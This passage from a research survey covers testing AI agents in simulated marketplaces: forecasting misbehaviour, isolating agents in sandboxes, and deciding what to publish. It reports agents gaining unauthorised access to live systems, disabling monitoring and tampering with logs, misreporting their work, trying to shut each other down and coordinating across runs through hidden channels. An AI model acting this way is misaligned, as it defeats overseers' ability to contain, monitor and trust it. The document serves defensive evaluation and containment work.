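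Researchers could measure whether agents in a simulated marketplace behave differently when they believe they are in a simulation. They could start runs from the same saved state and vary the platform's welcome message, which would mention a simulation in some runs, mention real customers in others, and keep its original wording in the rest. If the level of false listings were the same in all three groups, awareness of the simulation would be a less likely source of error. If it differed, the size of the difference would indicate how sensitive the result is to what agents are told. However, telling agents that invented customers are real is deceptive, and agents that learn to expect this may stop believing such messages.

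### Tests made from real conversations

Realistic tasks may not stop a model from recognising a test if the setup around them is obviously artificial. GDPval, one of the benchmarks in the study by Li and colleagues, consists of economically valuable work tasks. GPT-5.4 often judged the GDPval logs by the work itself and took them for real, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed explicit signs of an evaluation. In a simulated market, the giveaway could be a placeholder web address, or 100 customers who all write in the same style.

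OpenAI avoids having to invent the situation. In the method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe, researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare forecast and outcome. They measure the error as

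$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{r}, \frac{r}{f}\right)$$

where $f$ is the forecast rate and $r$ the real one. A forecast of 2% has an error of 2 whether the true rate is 1% or 4%.

Models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulated conversations as in real ones. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

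Predicting exact rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than simply assuming the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless call to a search tool as if it were a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

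Williams and colleagues traced this kind of error by having GPT-5.4 respond again, in the simulation, to its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were real, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. This is a problem for simulated marketplaces, whose agents do almost everything through tools.

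Few outside researchers can access a company's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were typically within a factor of about three or four. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what they had finished, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Chatbot conversations from those years contain few situations like those that agents now face.

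The method also simulates only one reply. The log's later messages might not fit that reply, so in a market a simulated buyer would have to continue the conversation. But some market failures need only one step. A second-hand platform could take moments when a real seller had already accepted an offer and another arrived, and measure how often an agent accepts the second offer too. This would give the platform a realistic mix of goods, prices and wording, but it would need its users' permission and would learn nothing about how a dispute unfolds afterwards.

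### Matching the patterns of a real market

Another approach is to simulate a whole market and check whether its overall patterns resemble those of real markets. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, November 2025) does this for a market in datasets. Each buyer has a goal, such as predicting basketball results, and a budget of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 units. Buyers can plan, search, buy and analyse, while sellers can set prices, update their data or offer new datasets. The market starts with ten buyers and five sellers and runs for up to 40 steps.

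The researchers compared the simulated trades with records from Ocean Protocol, a blockchain-based data marketplace. They looked at how purchases were spread across datasets, how many purchases each buyer made, and how often a buyer bought the same dataset again. They report that the simulation came closer to the real market on these measures than traditional models with simple fixed rules did.

Some of the resemblance may come from rules that the researchers set by hand. Half of all new buyers, on average, receive goals that reflect the best-selling datasets, which would concentrate sales on a few popular products whatever the agents decided. Buyers must leave once they have analysed data more than twice as often as they have bought it, which affects the number of purchases per buyer. The number of newcomers also depends on recent sales, $x$:

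$$f(x) = \frac{50}{1 + e^{-0.03(x-100)}}$$

About two newcomers arrive at each step when there have been no recent sales, and 25 arrive when there have been 100. Busy periods therefore attract more traders, which tends to keep the market busy. The study also measures how long busy periods last, so a good match on that measure could come from the arrival formula. Replacing the agents' choices with random ones while keeping all these rules would show how much the language models contribute, as Itkin's test did for EconAgent.

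Even if a simulated market perfectly matches the spread of sales in a real one, it may not predict fraud, because an honest market and one full of fraud can have the same spread of sales. To test whether a simulation predicts fraud, builders have to compare its fraud with that of a real market whose operator knows which sales were fraudulent. Matching old records is also easier than forecasting, because researchers can adjust the simulation until it fits.

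### Predicting a field trial in advance

OpenAI's practice of fixing the forecast before seeing the outcome can be adapted to agents that trade. The field trial could resemble Project Deal, with volunteers who agree to let agents sell their belongings. Suppose the question is whether a platform should reserve an item once its seller accepts an offer:

1. Choose failures that researchers can measure in the same way in both places. To detect overstated descriptions, someone has to inspect the volunteers' goods before trading begins.
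2. Build the simulation from what is known beforehand, including the goods, the volunteers' instructions, the platform's rules and the models.
3. Freeze the scoring code and publish a forecast with a range for each failure under each design. Publish a simple rival forecast too, such as the rates in the previous trial.
4. Run several simulated markets and several real ones under each design. The people who score the real trades should not know the forecasts.
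5. Compare the results for each kind of claim: which real failures never appeared in the simulation, whether it favoured the right design, and how far off its rates were.
6. Rerun the simulation with the goods, offers and delays that occurred in the field. Errors that disappear came from wrong assumptions about those inputs, and those that remain came from the simulated platform, people or agents.
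7. Publish every miss, and list the uses for which the simulation is not yet reliable.

The invented results below, in cases per 1,000 agreed sales, show how one trial can justify different levels of trust.

| Failure | No reservation: forecast | No reservation: field | Reservation: forecast | Reservation: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double promise | 80 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Overstated condition | 5 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
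| Deal moved off the platform to avoid a fee | Not forecast | 12 | Not forecast | 11 |

The simulation overestimated double promises by a factor of 2 to 2.5, but it correctly predicted that reservation would prevent most of them, so a platform could reasonably rely on it when deciding whether to use reservation. It underestimated how often descriptions were overstated by a factor of about four, perhaps because the simulated goods had fewer defects to hide. It missed fee avoidance because its platform charged no fees. Dividing the next forecast of double promises by 2.5 might make it more accurate, but the builders would need another trial to find out.

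Field trials have to be much larger than Project Deal to check rare failures. If 4 in every 1,000 sales involved a double promise, researchers would need about 2,500 sales to expect ten cases, and more to compare two designs. For now, researchers can use trials among volunteers to test forecasts of common failures, but they will probably have to wait for records from commercial platforms to test forecasts of rare ones.

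Some failures are too harmful to provoke in the field. Researchers can't let agents defraud unsuspecting customers to check whether a simulation correctly predicted the amount of fraud. They can plant fake listings among volunteers who have agreed to this and will be refunded, but people who expect fraud may be harder to fool. For the most dangerous behaviour, such as an attack by many agents at once, a simulation may be the only acceptable place to look. Its results will then support claims that the behaviour is possible, and perhaps some comparisons, but any rate they predict for deployment will be untested.

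## Keeping the agents contained

A simulation makes dangerous behaviour safer to study only if the agents can't act outside it. Live email accounts and open internet access make a testbed more realistic, but they also mean the agents' mistakes can reach strangers' inboxes and other companies' servers.

This happened in at least two sets of security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection left open by mistake. In the other set, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no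 escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm. All these models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so an ordinary shopping agent would probably be less dangerous.

### Permeable and impermeable economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "permeability" to mean how much an agent economy and the outside world can affect each other. If agents' trading causes a price crash, the damage stays inside an impermeable economy but can spread from a permeable one to people's savings. The paper cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers link to automated trading, as a warning.

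Tomašev and colleagues define a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It can be set up as an experiment, but it can also arise spontaneously as people start using agents. Unless something changes, they expect spontaneous growth to produce a vast economy that is probably permeable to the human one. No single company or government controls how permeable it is. A spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox economy is just AI agents taking part in the human economy.

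A research sandbox is an environment that a team deliberately builds around an experiment and can shut down. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) requires it to have ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and preserve evidence. These requirements go beyond isolation and describe most of a testbed.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully impermeable agent economy would be useless because its agents couldn't deal with people or ordinary businesses. This objection doesn't apply to a testbed, which can be useful even if nothing leaves it except the researchers' findings.

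Builders can also let information into a testbed while blocking actions that reach outside it. Incoming information, such as real listings and prices, provides much of the realism, while the harm comes from outgoing actions. A live connection makes it hard to allow one without the other, because an agent has to send a request to read a web page, and the request can carry private data. Giving agents a stored copy of the information avoids this problem. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents that forecast world events, gives them an archive of news articles up to the current simulated date and blocks every connection except the one to the model's provider.

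*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, routes all the email, web and messaging traffic its tasks require through services that record each request, but it leaves the agents' outbound internet access open. The tasks never tell agents to use the open internet, but this is weak protection because, as Anthropic warns, agents that can't complete a task often look for another way.

### Limits on each agent

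*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits what an agent can do, host isolation stops it from taking over the computer it runs on, and network isolation controls what it can contact.

Tooling isolation makes simulated marketplaces relatively easy to contain. An agent that can only search, send messages and make payments through the market's own server has no direct way to run a program. Agents in a simulated company workflow may need a command line, so the people building it have to rely more on the other two kinds of isolation.

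Host isolation requires giving each agent its own environment, which researchers delete or reset after the run. The institute's toolkit includes containers, which share the host computer's operating system, and virtual machines, which each run their own operating system and are better suited to high-risk tests. Stronger isolation can slow agents down. *Airlock* (2026) pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its contact with the outside world. This reduced file-system performance and slowed small network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. The lost bandwidth would matter little in a market whose agents exchange short messages.

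Anthropic advises blocking the internet by default and allowing a connection only to the model. The keys that authorise model calls should stay outside the agent's environment. The institute's software keeps them out by running outside the sandbox and sending in the commands that the model requests.

Agents should communicate only through channels that the researchers record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once an agent can communicate through an unfiltered channel. Researchers should also record the agents' actions, because an agent may misreport what it did. The sandbox in *AgentCanary* (2026) can log the programs an agent starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens. These logs need to be out of the agents' reach. *Airlock* reports that audits after recent incidents found agents disabling monitoring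 and tampering with logs. In an experiment, this would ruin the evidence even if nobody outside came to harm.

### Money, data and passwords with no outside value

An agent that gets out of the testbed should have nothing valuable to take with it. The testbed's money can be entries in its own ledger, and its passwords should open only accounts inside the testbed. A common mistake is to copy a company's real configuration files, which may contain working passwords, into a simulated office.

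Personal data is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues left buyers' and sellers' identities out of BazaarBench's eBay data, and used a script to search the invented traders' profiles for anything resembling personal information. The script flagged nothing in any of the three markets, but they caution that some personal information could remain. Tomitsuka and colleagues used public records of real New York restaurants and addresses in their food-delivery simulation, and renamed some restaurants in the version they released. An invented fraud attributed to a real restaurant could damage its reputation.

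Invented names can also clash with real ones. In one of the incidents Anthropic describes, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder to tell what was part of the exercise. Builders can avoid this by giving simulated companies addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

Containment also depends on what researchers tell the agents. The Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, so when they found evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit their belief that the systems were simulated. Anthropic therefore recommends replacing "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if the sandbox fails, with "You should not access the internet", which still applies.

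### Spending limits and a way to stop everyone

A testbed still spends real money on model calls, so the whole run needs a spending limit, even if each agent has one. If 100 agents may each spend $50, a run can cost $5,000, or more if agents can start helpers with their own allowances. A limit on the whole run is easy to enforce if all model calls pass through one relay, which can refuse further calls once the run reaches the limit.

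The relay can also be the first part of an emergency stop, but cutting off the models doesn't stop programs that agents have already started. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, deals with a version of this problem. It halts the building agent's container before it starts the scoring environment, because a leftover background program could otherwise reach that environment at an address it already knew. A complete stop for a marketplace would:

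1. refuse all new model calls
2. freeze every agent's environment, including background programs, without deleting the evidence
3. cancel queued messages, payments and scheduled jobs
4. revoke every password and access key

Stopping the agents should not depend on their cooperation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible (to accept correction or shutdown) even when each agent in it is corrigible. This could happen if an agent passes its task to another agent and then shuts down when told to, while the other agent carries on.

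Agents can also act faster than a person can stop them. If 1,000 agents each act every 20 seconds, they take 6,000 actions in the two minutes a person might need to read an alert and respond. Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Builders of a simulated market could test their own stop mechanism by telling some agents to schedule later actions, stopping a trial run halfway through, and checking that no actions run afterwards.

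Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to test the sandbox before they begin their evaluations. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

### Why isolating each agent doesn't isolate the group

Two agents on separate machines can still affect each other through anything they share. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of one model a virtual machine each. All three had to rewrite the same program, stored on a fourth machine, but each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anderson reports that the agents often took extreme action against one another, including trying to shut each other down. The researchers had given them conflicting goals, so the experiment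 doesn't show how often ordinary agents would do this.

Contact between agents had more serious results in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents fully isolated from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research.

Agents that can communicate can also combine their permissions. Suppose a shop's agent can read customers' addresses but can't send outside email, and a carrier's agent can send outside email but can't see the addresses. Neither can leak the addresses alone, but together they can if the shop's agent passes them to the carrier's agent. A builder who checks each agent's permissions separately would miss this, so the builder has to check what the agents could do together.

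Numbers make containment harder too. If each agent independently has a chance $p$ of finding a flaw in its sandbox, the chance that at least one of $N$ agents finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 1,000 agents, this is 63%. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so the true figure could be lower. But if they can communicate, a single success may be enough for all of them.

Builders can look for hidden channels by listing every service that more than one agent can reach, including file stores, search indexes and shared calendars, and checking whether one agent can leave something there that another can read. They can then give each agent its own copy or make the shared one read-only. They also need to clear shared services between runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, according to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents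 in other runs.

A marketplace can't remove every shared service, because buyers have to read sellers' listings. Agents could hide a message in a listing, and the log would record the message without showing what it meant. Before the main experiment, researchers could tell two agents to try to exchange a secret number outside the permitted channels, which would extend Anthropic's escape test from one agent to a pair. During the experiment, a monitor should see all the agents' logs together. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring agents one at a time missed attacks split into harmless-looking pieces.

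### What to publish

Other teams need a testbed's code and logs to check its results, but the same files may contain instructions for making agents misbehave and examples of fraud that worked.

Wang and colleagues released nearly everything for BazaarBench, including the simulator, saved states, interaction records and adversarial prompts. They acknowledge that people could misuse the prompts, but published them to document the experiments and support work on safer agents and platform rules. They also point out that the simulator has no link to live accounts, payments or users. That reduces the risk from running the simulator, but people could still copy the prompts and use them elsewhere, although anyone who wants an agent to advertise goods it doesn't own can easily write that instruction themselves. The records of successful frauds are probably more useful to a criminal, because they show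 which messages persuaded buyers' agents to go ahead.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, since developers may train later models on the released material. Tomitsuka and colleagues generated two versions of their simulated delivery company. They released one with its tasks and tools and kept the other for official scoring. The private version has different customers, couriers and answers. Marketplace builders could do the same with their adversarial tests, letting outsiders submit a model and get back scores without seeing the attacks.

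The investigation of the July incident is an example of staged access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove any non-public information from their public report. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers learn more than they would from a company's own account, but they can't repeat the analysis.

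Some material is useful to other builders and carries little risk. The UK AI Security Institute has released its sandboxing tools, and UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announces the publication of further parts of the system behind its evaluations. For a simulated marketplace, a reasonable division might be:

| Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Environment code, market rules, ordinary prompts and logs | Everyone |
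| Simple adversarial prompts, such as "list goods you do not own" | Everyone |
| Attacks refined over many attempts, and full records of frauds that worked | Researchers who apply and agree to conditions |
| Tasks reserved for scoring | Nobody outside the team, which runs submitted models itself |
| Flaws in real software or commercial agents | The maker first, and everyone once there is a fix |

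Restricting access means that someone has to assess applications for years after the project's funding ends, and researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval. A team can reduce these problems by publishing versions of the restricted records with the persuasive wording removed but the actions, prices and outcomes intact. Outsiders could then recalculate every score that comes from the ground-truth record, and only those checking an LLM judge's decisions would need the original messages.
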